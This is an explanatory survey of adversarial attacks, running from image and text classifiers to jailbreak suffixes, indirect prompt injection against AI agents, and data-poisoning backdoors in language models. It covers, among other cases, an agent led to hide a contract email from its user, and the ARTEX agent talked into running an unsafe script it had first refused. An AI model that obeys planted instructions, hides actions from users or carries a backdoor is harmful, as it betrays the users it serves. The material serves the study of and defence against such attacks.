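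Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each pixel averages +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A classifier uses a single training image as a template and scores a new image by multiplying matching pixels and adding up the products. An image of the same class scores about 10,000, give or take 2,600, so the sign of the score is nearly always right. But the template is mostly noise, and its pixels average about 4 in absolute value. An attacker who moves every pixel of the new image by 0.5 against the sign of the matching template pixel lowers the score by about 0.5 × 10,000 × 4 = 20,000, which reverses the answer. If the template is instead the average of 16 training images, much of its noise cancels, and the same attack lowers the score by only about 6,500.

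Schmidt and colleagues proved that no training method or type of model can avoid the gap in this setting, and found a similar gap on popular image datasets. But photographs are not noisy copies of one average picture, and the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) notes that the number of examples needed depends on how the data are distributed.

A shortage of data does not explain the relabelling experiment either. According to Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial examples in Schmidt's model would be useless as training examples of the other class. They still think the need for more data follows naturally from their own account. A robust classifier has to ignore fragile features, so it gets less information from each image and needs more images.

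### Concepts that share directions

Neural networks seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions by giving each concept a direction that overlaps slightly with others, which is called superposition. Because of the overlap, changing one concept also changes the readings for others slightly. Suppose 100 unrelated concepts each overlap with "cat" by 0.1. An attacker who shifts each by only 0.05, always in the direction that favours "cat", raises the reading for "cat" by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. This is the linear argument applied to concepts inside the network instead of pixels.

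Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of concepts per dimension. They hesitated to say how far this applied to real networks, since other theories explain adversarial examples without superposition.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) goes further and argues that superposition is at least one of the causes. It also suggests that perturbations look like noise because the attack alters many concepts whose only connection to the target is a shared direction. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) presents theory and experiments in which superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable. That it isn't necessary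 fits Tanay and Griffin's analysis, in which even a linear classifier becomes vulnerable when its boundary tilts.

### Which explanations predict transfer?

Adversarial examples often fool models with a different design or different training images, which one model's quirks cannot explain. The geometric argument guarantees that each imperfect model has errors nearby, but not that two models have them in the same places. If a shortage of data were the cause, we would expect little transfer between models trained on separate data. In the 10,000-pixel example, the perturbation that lowers the score from one single-image template by 20,000 lowers the score from a template made with another image by only about 800. Yet Szegedy and colleagues found substantial transfer between networks trained on separate halves of a dataset.

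The linear account predicts transfer. Models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a perturbation that lines up with one model's weights also lines up with another's. This doesn't explain why the weights are similar. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that the fragile features are in the data, where any model can find them. To test this, they trained five network designs on relabelled photographs made with a ResNet-50. The designs that scored higher on ordinary test photographs were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five designs are a small sample, but Nakkiran's results fit the same trend, because his perturbations neither transferred nor taught a new classifier anything useful.

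Superposition could produce transfer in a related way. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, correlations in the training data constrain how a network arranges its concepts. Networks trained on similar data would then have similar overlaps between concepts, and the same perturbation would work on all of them.

These accounts mostly explain different things, so they can be combined. Linear arithmetic describes how small changes build up once a model has weights in fragile directions, while fragile features, overfitting and superposition may explain why it has them. Tanay and Griffin had already allowed for two of these reasons in 2016, when they proposed that some adversarial examples result from making the boundary more accurate and others from tilting it in a way that improves nothing. The first kind resembles what Ilyas and colleagues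 found, and the second resembles Nakkiran's bugs. The disagreement is over claims that one cause is primary, such as the claim about linearity in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

### Do the same perturbations affect people?

If fragile features predict labels, human vision might respond to some of them too. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* describes a test with perturbations that transferred strongly between vision models. The researchers also adapted the models to match the first stages of human vision. The perturbations influenced which labels people chose when they had limited time to look.

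In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered versions of a picture, without time pressure, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version perturbed towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 brightness levels out of 256.

Both effects are far weaker than the effects on classifiers. People in the second study had to choose one of the two pictures, so a slight preference doesn't mean that anyone mistook another object for a cat. The results still suggest that human vision is somewhat sensitive to the patterns that classifiers use. But perturbations strong enough to fool many models may contain faint traces of the target's visible shape, and people may be responding to those traces instead.

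## How are text classifiers fooled when words cannot change by small amounts?

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't change a word by a similarly small amount. A text classifier splits its input into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, and looks up an embedding (a list of numbers) for each one. An attacker can compute a gradient for those numbers and use it to change them slightly, as in the image attacks. But the resulting numbers almost never match a real token, so the attacker can't turn them back into text. Some early attacks switched to the token with the nearest embedding. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, pointed out that this can put an irrelevant word into the sentence, because words with similar embeddings don't always have similar meanings.

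Text also needs a different measure of distance. Researchers usually count the changed words or use edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Neither measures how much the meaning changes. Replacing "good" with "bad" in "this was a good movie" changes one word, but a classifier that then switches from positive to negative is correct. An attack on text therefore needs a way to search through possible edits and a check that the original label is still correct for the edited text.

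### HotFlip: using the gradient to rank swaps

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to compare swaps between real characters. They represented each character in a text as a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet, with 1 for the character that is present and 0 for the rest. Swapping a for b changes a's entry from 1 to 0 and b's from 0 to 1, so the first-order estimate of the effect on the loss L is

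change in L ≈ ∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

where x_a and x_b are the two entries at that position. If the gradient there is 0.2 for "a", 1.1 for "b" and −0.4 for "c", replacing "a" with "b" should raise the loss by 0.9, and replacing it with "c" should lower the loss by 0.6.

A 200-character message written in a 70-character alphabet has 200 × 69 = 13,800 possible single-character swaps. HotFlip estimates the effect of all of them from one run of the model and one backpropagation. The estimates are rough because gradients are reliable only for small changes, and a swap is a large one. To combine several swaps, HotFlip uses a beam search, computing a new gradient after each swap and keeping the ten most promising sequences.

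Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that read news items character by character and sorted them into four topics. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in one item switched the classifier's answer from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%. When it could change up to 10% of the characters, the attack made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the items. People's median accuracy on the same task fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%, so the typos rarely hid the meaning.

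Swapping whole words worked far less well. The researchers required each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word and a similar embedding. With one or two swaps, they could fool a film-review classifier on only 41 sentences, or 2% of those it had classified correctly.

### TextFooler: ranking and substituting words

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, reported much higher success with TextFooler, a black-box attack that needs only the classifier's scores:

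1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the correct label's score falls. This is the word's importance: I(w) = P(label | text) − P(label | text without w). If the deletion changes the label, add the rise in the new label's score.
2. Start with the most important word, ignoring function words such as "the", and list up to 50 words with the closest embeddings. The embeddings come from a set built to place synonyms close together.
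3. Discard candidates with a different part of speech, and any that move an embedding of the whole sentence too far from the original.
4. Try the remaining candidates. If any of them changes the label, use the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the correct label's score most, and go on to the next word.

Suppose a classifier gives "a tedious film with clumsy dialogue" a 0.94 probability of being negative (all scores in this example are invented). Deleting "tedious" lowers the probability to 0.61, deleting "clumsy" lowers it to 0.70, and deleting any other word barely changes it. The attack ranks words by these drops, so it starts with "tedious" (0.33) and then moves to "clumsy" (0.24). The altered sentence must keep a similarity of at least 0.80 to the original.

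| Word | Candidate | Similarity to original | P(negative) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tedious | boring | 0.95 | 0.95 | no help |
| tedious | lengthy | 0.88 | 0.66 | kept |
| tedious | exhaustive | 0.71 | not tried | too dissimilar |
| clumsy | awkward | 0.86 | 0.57 | label unchanged |
| clumsy | ungainly | 0.85 | 0.44 | chosen |
| clumsy | uneven | 0.81 | 0.36 | changes the label, but less similar |

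The attack takes 12 queries: one for the original sentence, six for the deletions and five for the candidates. It returns "a lengthy film with ungainly dialogue", which the classifier labels positive.

Jin and colleagues mainly attacked BERT, a Google language model that they had trained further to classify text. On single sentences from film reviews, TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by replacing about one word in six, using an average of 166 queries per sentence. When they replaced the same share of words at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%, so much of the attack's effect comes from the ranking step. On full-length film reviews, the attack transferred poorly between models. Two other classifiers still labelled 75% to 90% of the altered reviews correctly when the attack had used a different model.

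### When does a substitution still count?

In the invented example, "lengthy" is a milder complaint than "tedious", and "ungainly" is an unnatural way to describe dialogue. Morris, Lifland and colleagues found in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) that such problems were common in real attacks. In one example, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The attack counted as a success because the classifier changed its label from positive to negative, although many readers would agree with the new label.

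Morris and colleagues proposed four kinds of constraint on an altered text: it should keep its meaning, remain grammatical, differ from the original in few characters, and not look tampered with. Which of these apply depends on the attacker. Someone submitting a plagiarised essay to a checker needs correct grammar, while someone sharing a pirated document can leave visible changes, because the people who download it don't mind them.

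Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28, and those of an earlier attack, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. According to a grammar checker, 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's had more errors than the originals. Jin and colleagues had reported much better ratings for TextFooler, with an average similarity of 0.91 out of 1 for film-review sentences. But their judges rated how similar two sentences were, and Morris and colleagues argue that people may call sentences similar because they share most of their words.

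Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's checks until people agreed, on average, that the altered text kept its meaning. They had to require a similarity of at least 0.9 between each word and its replacement, and 0.98 between the original and altered sentences, on a scale where 1 is identical. They also rejected any swap that added a grammatical error. The table gives the attack's success rate against BERT.

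| Texts | TextFooler's own checks | Stricter checks |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Sentences from film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI sentence pairs | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word-similarity check accounted for most of the fall in success rate. Removing it raised the rate to between 53% and 87%, whereas removing the grammar check added less than two percentage points. Changing the search method made little difference. Under the strict rules, GeneticAttack's search succeeded on 12.0% of the film-review sentences and TextFooler's on 10.6%, but GeneticAttack's used more than 160 times as many queries. GeneticAttack's search also succeeded slightly more often under the loose rules, so TextFooler's apparent advance over GeneticAttack came from looser checks.

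These results undermine the claim that swapping synonyms easily fools BERT, but they don't show that BERT resists rewording in general. A sentence-similarity minimum of 0.98 probably rejects some changes that keep the meaning. The attacks also replaced single words, and Morris and colleagues left open whether full paraphrases that keep the meaning would work better.

### One string for many inputs

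The attacks above search again for every text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short strings that cause the same error when added to almost any input. They called these strings universal triggers, though nobody has planted anything in the model beforehand. The search starts with a string such as "the the the" in front of a batch of texts. For each position, it looks for the token whose embedding e′ makes

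(e′ − e) · ∇L

as small as possible, where e is the current token's embedding and ∇L is the gradient of the loss for the attacker's chosen label, averaged over the batch. This is HotFlip's estimate applied to embeddings. The search then tests the best candidates on the batch and repeats. Attacks on chat models later adapted this kind of token search.

Wallace and colleagues excluded words that express sentiment from their search, since adding "amazing" to a review would change its meaning. The search found "zoning tapping fiennes", which reduced one classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A single word was enough to fool models that judge whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Putting "nobody" before the second sentence reduced a model's accuracy from 89.5% to 0.03% on pairs where the second sentence followed from the first.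 "Nobody" arguably changes the sentence's meaning, but "championship" lowered accuracy to 0.83% without changing it. Both words also worked on a third model that the search had not used.

Wallace and colleagues attribute these errors to biases in the training data, where certain words tend to occur with certain labels. Their explanation resembles the account that image classifiers rely on predictive but fragile features.

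The strings are easy to notice. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple rules can detect ungrammatical ones like "zoning tapping fiennes", and tries to generate strings that read naturally. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) had already reported strings that fooled classifiers and looked natural to people.

### Typos, look-alikes and invisible characters

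An attacker can misspell a word instead of finding a synonym. Many older classifiers had a fixed vocabulary and gave every other word the same "unknown" embedding, so the embedding for "artsit" had no relation to the one for "artist". Gao and colleagues' attack, DeepWordBug, scores each word's importance and then swaps, replaces, deletes or inserts a letter in the highest-scoring words. It lowered a news classifier's accuracy from 90.5% to about 25%, though it was allowed a generous 30 edits in texts that averaged about 40 words.

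Typos can also make spam easier to detect. In the emails that Gao and colleagues used, 70% of unknown words occurred in spam, so misspelling worked better for making legitimate mail look like spam than for making spam look legitimate. Hummel and colleagues saw a similar effect when they applied a fixed list of edits, such as "netw0rk" for "network", to text messages. None of the spam they displayed got past a filter built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and the edits caused the filter to catch one spam message it had originally missed. Edits chosen without regard to the model are a weak test of it, as is random noise in an image.

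Other edits leave no visible typo. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same but have different codes in Unicode, the standard that numbers characters. *Attacking Neural Text Detectors* (2020) replaced every "a" and "e" in machine-written text with Cyrillic look-alikes, and a detector then recognised only 0.26% of the texts as machine-written.

Unicode also contains characters with no width, which an attacker can put inside a word without changing how it looks. *Fall of Giants* (2021) lists 24 such characters and notes that phishers had used some of them in 2018 to get malicious links past Microsoft's filters. Another control character makes text run from right to left. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) explains that an attacker can store a word backwards and use this character to display it the right way round, so a person reads "free" while the model receives "eerf".

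In 2022 Nicholas Boucher and colleagues fooled language classifiers with these tricks, along with characters that delete their neighbours on screen, in sentences that looked unchanged. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) explains that the altered words become either "unknown" or the wrong word fragments. Such edits largely solve the problem of preserving meaning, because the reader sees the original text, but they also have to arrive intact. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) checked this with text messages. Invisible characters and look-alikes arrived intact, but the messaging app corrupted the right-to-left character as the sender composed the message.

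### What text normalisation can repair

Text normalisation converts a message to a standard form before classification. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (October 2025) tested a version that corrects spelling and splits words that have been run together. They trained five classifiers on normalised emails, then attacked them with DeepWordBug on 498 phishing emails. They normalised the emails that had fooled each classifier and tested those again. The last column of the table shows results for separate classifiers that used only basic cleaning, such as removing punctuation and numbers.

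| Classifier | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under DeepWordBug | Fooling emails caught after normalisation | Fooling emails caught after basic cleaning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.0% | 2.4% | 94.2% | 15.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 47.9% | 29.9% | 46.7% | 16.9% |
| Random forest | 63.5% | 27.1% | 87.3% | 15.5% |
| Neural network | 87.4% | 4.6% | 88.8% | 18.2% |
| Support vector machine | 87.8% | 5.2% | 77.5% | 85.1% |

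Normalisation undid much of the damage. Logistic regression's 94.2% leaves out the 55 emails it had missed before the attack, so it doesn't show that the classifier did better than it had originally. If normalisation changed none of their other answers, logistic regression would catch about 84% of all 498 emails and the random forest about 59%. The support vector machine's 85.1% after basic cleaning is out of line with the other classifiers and may be a reporting error, since the average email length given for that test matches the other set of emails. The counts for two classifiers are also inconsistent. For example, the attack fooled the support vector machine with 411 emails, but the retest covers 436.

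On ordinary mail, normalisation lowered the nearest-neighbour classifier's detection rate for phishing from 81% to 66%. Kulal and colleagues write that normalisation consistently improved their classifiers, but for the type of embedding used in these tests, only the support vector machine had a clearly better balance between catching phishing and avoiding false alarms.

The test also favoured the defence, because the attack finished before the spelling corrector ran and so didn't have to find typos the corrector would fail to fix. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker could adapt by deleting more letters. DeepWordBug had reduced a news classifier's accuracy to about 14%. A spelling corrector raised it to 62% when the attack deleted one letter from each chosen word, but only to 34% when it deleted two.

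Software can remove invisible characters and convert many look-alike characters using tables that the Unicode Consortium publishes. It has to allow for legitimate uses, since Russian is written in Cyrillic and Persian spelling uses one of the zero-width characters. Spelling correction can't repair a typo that forms another real word, such as "hips" for "ships". It also doesn't change synonyms or the office vocabulary in a good word attack, because those words are spelled correctly.

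Normalisation can remove useful evidence, since odd spelling is a sign of spam. Hummel and colleagues' edits had made the filter catch a spam message it had missed, but when they normalised the edited message, the filter missed it again.

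## How do crafted inputs make large language models misbehave?

Researchers can count a spam filter's mistakes, such as delivering an advertisement, by checking its decisions against the true labels. A large language model writes a reply by predicting one token after another, and many different replies to the same request may be acceptable. To measure an attack on such a model, researchers first have to decide which replies count as misbehaviour.

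Vassilev and colleagues divide these attacks by who carries them out. In direct prompting, the attacker is the user, who may want something the developer trained the model to refuse. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past such a refusal. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants text in a web page, email or file that the model will read while working for a user, who is often the victim.

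### Judging a reply

The simplest way to judge a reply is to search it for particular words or phrases. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) counted a reply as toxic if it contained a chosen phrase. In one test, a chatbot swore at the user, then said it was joking and was programmed to be polite. The search still counted the reply as toxic. A word search can also miss a harmful reply that contains none of the listed phrases.

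Judging whether an attack worked is easier when the model runs an agent, a program that lets it act by calling tools, because software can check which actions it took. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models acting as agents. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker uses text in a marketing email to try to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored whether the agent's reply hid this from the user.

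The second test considerably lowers the official attack success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply passed the second test in only about 53% of those, so its official rate was 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest official rate, 0.5%, but took the harmful action about four times as often as that. Users may care more about whether an agent takes a harmful action, such as sending money to a stranger, than about whether its reply mentions it.

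The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging, and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those judged. Dziemian and colleagues use the larger total, so they count every attempt that a participant didn't submit as a failure.

### Optimising the opening of a reply

By early 2023, people had written many jailbreaks by hand, but automatic searches for them did badly. Carlini and colleagues let two published search methods insert up to 30 tokens into a conversation, and neither succeeded more than 8% of the time on Vicuna, an open chatbot trained to avoid toxic replies. To learn whether the model was robust or the attacks were weak, they tested the attacks on an older model, GPT-2, using cases that brute force had already solved. The better method solved only 11% of these cases,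 and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. They conjectured that a stronger search would succeed where these two had failed.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, published one the following month. Their attack leaves the user's request unchanged and adds a suffix to it. Because there is no single correct output to aim for, they didn't specify the harmful answer. They chose only an opening that agrees to the request, since a model that has begun by agreeing tends to continue. The attack minimises

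loss = −log(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₕ)

where p₁ is the probability that the reply starts with the first token of the opening, p₂ is the probability of the second token given the first, and so on up to the last of its h tokens. Suppose that an opening has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.9. Their product is 0.009, so the loss is 4.7. A suffix that raises the first probability to 0.6 lowers the loss to 1.3.

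Like HotFlip, the search uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps, then measures the true loss for a sample of them and keeps the best. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, considered swaps at only one position at a time. AutoPrompt made Vicuna write an exact harmful string 25% of the time, and the new method did so 88% of the time.

Zou and colleagues looked for one suffix that worked for many requests by adding up the losses for several requests and several open models, much as attackers on image classifiers combine surrogates. The suffixes also transferred to commercial models, succeeding up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT rates were high because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. If so, the developers had unintentionally built the kind of surrogate that Papernot and colleagues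 trained on a target's answers.

All of these models are now obsolete, and later attacks often don't use gradients. Vassilev and colleagues describe some that use random search and others in which one language model writes the prompts and another judges the target's replies. For these, the attacker only needs to be able to query the target. Some attacks are spread over several turns of conversation, each of which looks harmless. Others require the text to read naturally, which Zou's suffixes generally did not. In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues judged that leading models were still vulnerable to many of these methods.

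### Why images are easier to optimise

Carlini and colleagues had far more success when they attacked through a picture. The gradient predicts the effect of small pixel changes much better than the effect of token swaps, and an attacker can adjust every pixel at once. The researchers computed the gradient from the reply back through the language model and the image encoder to the pixels, then used projected gradient descent to adjust the pixels so that the reply was more likely to open with harmful text. The attack succeeded every time on all four model versions they tested. Two were versions of Mini GPT-4, which is built on Vicuna, the chatbot that had resisted at least 92% of the text attacks.

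These were white-box attacks on small open models, and each started from an image of random noise with effectively no limit on how much the pixels could change. Carlini and colleagues call LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the other models, but the average changes needed, which they report as L2 distances, differ only by a factor of about three to five.

*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) groups 65 studies of attacks on models that take several kinds of input according to the attacker's main goal. In 20 the attacker sought wrong answers or descriptions, in 21 jailbreaks, and in 14 control of what the model does, while in 11 the attacker tampered with training (one study appears in two groups). Images or video featured in 58 of the studies, and 36 assumed a black-box attacker. These counts reflect what researchers chose to study, so they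 are weak evidence that images are the easiest way to attack these models. But the survey gives two reasons to expect that they are. Safety training is usually strongest for text, and image encoders inherit the weaknesses of earlier vision models.

An attacker can put an instruction in a picture by writing words in it, which the model reads much as a person would, or by optimising a pattern of pixels that means nothing to a person but has the same effect on the model as a command. Jain and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Fu and colleagues that used optimised images to make a model call tools, such as a calendar, when the user's request gave it no reason to. Unlike the attacks on image encoders described earlier, which made a model misreport what a picture showed, these attacks change what the model does.

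### Instructions hidden in data

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection. One target was Bing's chat assistant, which could read the web page open in a user's browser. Hidden text on the page could change how the assistant behaved.

The weakness arises because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved page reach the language model as one sequence of tokens. Markers can show where each part starts, but the model learns to treat the parts differently only through training, and nothing in the usual design forces it to. Ordinary software can store a customer's message without running it as code, but Greshake and colleagues argue that a model processing text from the web is doing something close to running a stranger's program.

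A model can't ignore every instruction it finds in a document, because users often want it to follow some. For example, a user might ask an agent to work through a shared list of tasks or install a program according to its manual. Whether the agent should obey a particular sentence depends on who wrote it and what the user would want, and the model often has to infer both from the text.

Measured attack success rates against agents range from zero to nearly 100%. The table combines results from the competition, from the benchmark *LivePI* (2026), which varies where the attacker plants the text, and from *IterInject* (2026), which tests an attack that revises its planted text in response to feedback. The last four rows are Anthropic's figures for its Claude models, reported by VentureBeat and in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

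| Target | What the rate counts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 13 models in the competition | every attempt | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Five models reading planted emails | every test case | 2% to 20% |
| Four models facing revised text | cases that succeeded after any number of revisions | 35% to 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, same conditions | success by the 200th attempt | 78.6% |
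| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's general test | success within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, web browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |

Much of the variation in success rates comes from how many tries the attacker gets. In *IterInject*, the starting texts succeeded in 19 of 992 cases, and revision raised this to 635. Successful attacks needed about three versions on average. A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks may therefore be a poor predictor of how often an attacker would succeed if they could see the result and try again.

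Repeated attempts don't always help, though. The success rate against Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts was 78.6%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would be practically certain to succeed by then, which suggests that attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios but keep failing in others. Anthropic's safeguards reduced the rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

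Newer models are harder to mislead. On Gray Swan's test, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Even if the 129 scenarios behind the zero in the last row were a random sample of real attacks, a true rate of about 2% could produce that result. The Decoder notes that OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Other sources give much higher rates. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation in which attacks on coding agents such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot succeeded 50% to 80% of the time. In the competition, coding was the most resistant of the three settings, with 2.5% of attempts succeeding. The attacks, models and counting methods differ, so these two figures don't show that agents have become safer or that either test was wrong.

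Dziemian and colleagues regard their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers would usually have to guess both. But "upper bound" is too strong, since a more skilled or persistent attacker with the same information could do better than the average participant.

### Misdirecting the hacking agent ARTEX

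In November 2026, security researchers used prompt injection against ARTEX, an AI agent that searches computer systems for weaknesses and exploits them. According to The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026), the FBI has warned that criminals have used it against banks, hospitals and governments since at least August. ARTEX reads text from the systems it scans, so an intended victim can plant instructions there.

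The Danish company Baldur Security used a site it controlled to get the agent ARTEX to run a script that gave Baldur remote control of the environment where the agent was running (Landymore, 2026, *You Know the Fearsome AI Hacker That's Terrorizing the World Right Now?*). Comments in the site's home page pointed to the script and looked like a developer's accidental leak of secret keys. The agent at first refused to run the script, correctly judging it unsafe, but ran it after the server returned misleading errors that made the step look like routine troubleshooting. Baldur documented only one such run, with one underlying model, GLM-5.3.

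A second company, NebuSec, tested plainer wording and got the opposite result. It planted eight direct instructions in decoy services, and the agent downloaded seven but acted on none. Yet in 33 of 36 runs (92%) on NebuSec's first six decoys, ARTEX executed code hidden in material the agent would normally handle, such as a software repository. Those decoys worked more like ordinary booby-trapped files than like persuasion. Because NebuSec chose the scenarios itself, the 92% isn't an estimate of how often the trick would work on criminals.

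Similar tools had this weakness before ARTEX. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning showed in *Cybersecurity AI* (August 2025) that malicious web servers could hijack AI security agents sent to examine them. They compared the problem to cross-site scripting, an old type of attack in which a website passes on a stranger's text and the visitor's browser runs it as code.

### Are these evasion attacks?

Optimised suffixes and images clearly count as evasion attacks, because the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged, uses a gradient to change the model's input, and can build the attack on a surrogate model. Vassilev and colleagues describe optimised prompts as similar to attacks on classifiers.

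Even handwritten attacks transfer between models. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful injections from the competition on all 13 models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of those that had worked on the much weaker Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. One participant wrote a family of 63 nearly identical texts that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, making it a plain-language counterpart of a universal perturbation.

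Attacks on language models differ from attacks on image classifiers in what limits the attacker. An altered picture must usually stay within a small distance ε of the original, called the perturbation budget. A user trying to jailbreak a chatbot has no original message to preserve and nobody to hide the wording from. Someone planting text in an email is limited by which part of the input they control and what the victim will notice, but these limits don't define a distance between two texts.

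Many of these attacks also need no computation. Greshake and colleagues point out that prompt injection takes less technical skill than earlier attacks on machine learning, and little knowledge of the model. In the competition, participants imitated the model's reasoning, offered rewards and threatened punishments. The most successful of these strategies worked in 4.3% of the attempts that used it, not far above the overall average of 3.2%.

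An agent that obeys a planted email also makes a different kind of error from a classifier that calls a panda a gibbon. The classifier has misidentified the image, while the agent may have interpreted the email correctly but followed the wrong person's instructions. This still fits the broad definition of evasion. But without an agreed limit on the size of a change (ε), researchers can't plot accuracy against attack strength as they do for image classifiers, or prove that a model is safe from every change below a given size.

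## How does an evasion attack differ from a backdoor, and where do the two meet?

In the attacks described so far, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and looks for inputs that it gets wrong. An attacker who has access to a model before anyone uses it can instead plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that the attacker later switches on with a chosen input pattern, called the trigger. Attackers usually plant backdoors by poisoning the training data.

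### Planting a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a user who pays someone else to train a network. The user specifies the network's design and keeps some test images back to check the accuracy of the finished model. A dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor as follows:

1. Choose a trigger and the wrong label it should produce.
2. Copy a random share of the training images, add the trigger to the copies and give them the wrong label.
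3. Train the network on the original and altered images together.

For handwritten digits, the trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of making the classifier mistake one digit for another. The trigger failed on at most 0.09% of images. The error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so the user's accuracy check would not reveal the backdoor.

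They then planted backdoors in a road-sign detector. When the trigger was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note, the detector labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without a backdoor. A real Post-it note on a stop sign near the researchers' office had the same effect. A picture of a bomb also worked as a trigger, but this backdoor lowered accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 76.3%. A user who checked each type of sign separately might have noticed that drop.

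Some of the backdoor's effect survived when the researchers retrained the detector's last layers on untampered Swedish signs. The retrained detector classified 74.9% of ordinary signs correctly, but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A detector with no backdoor classified 72.7% and 70.2% correctly.

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a language model without training it, because developers collect much of the training text from the public web. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of this text, which for a large model would be an unrealistic amount. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested a fixed number of documents instead. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training text.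 Each document had an ordinary opening, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The researchers also fine-tuned an existing chat model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

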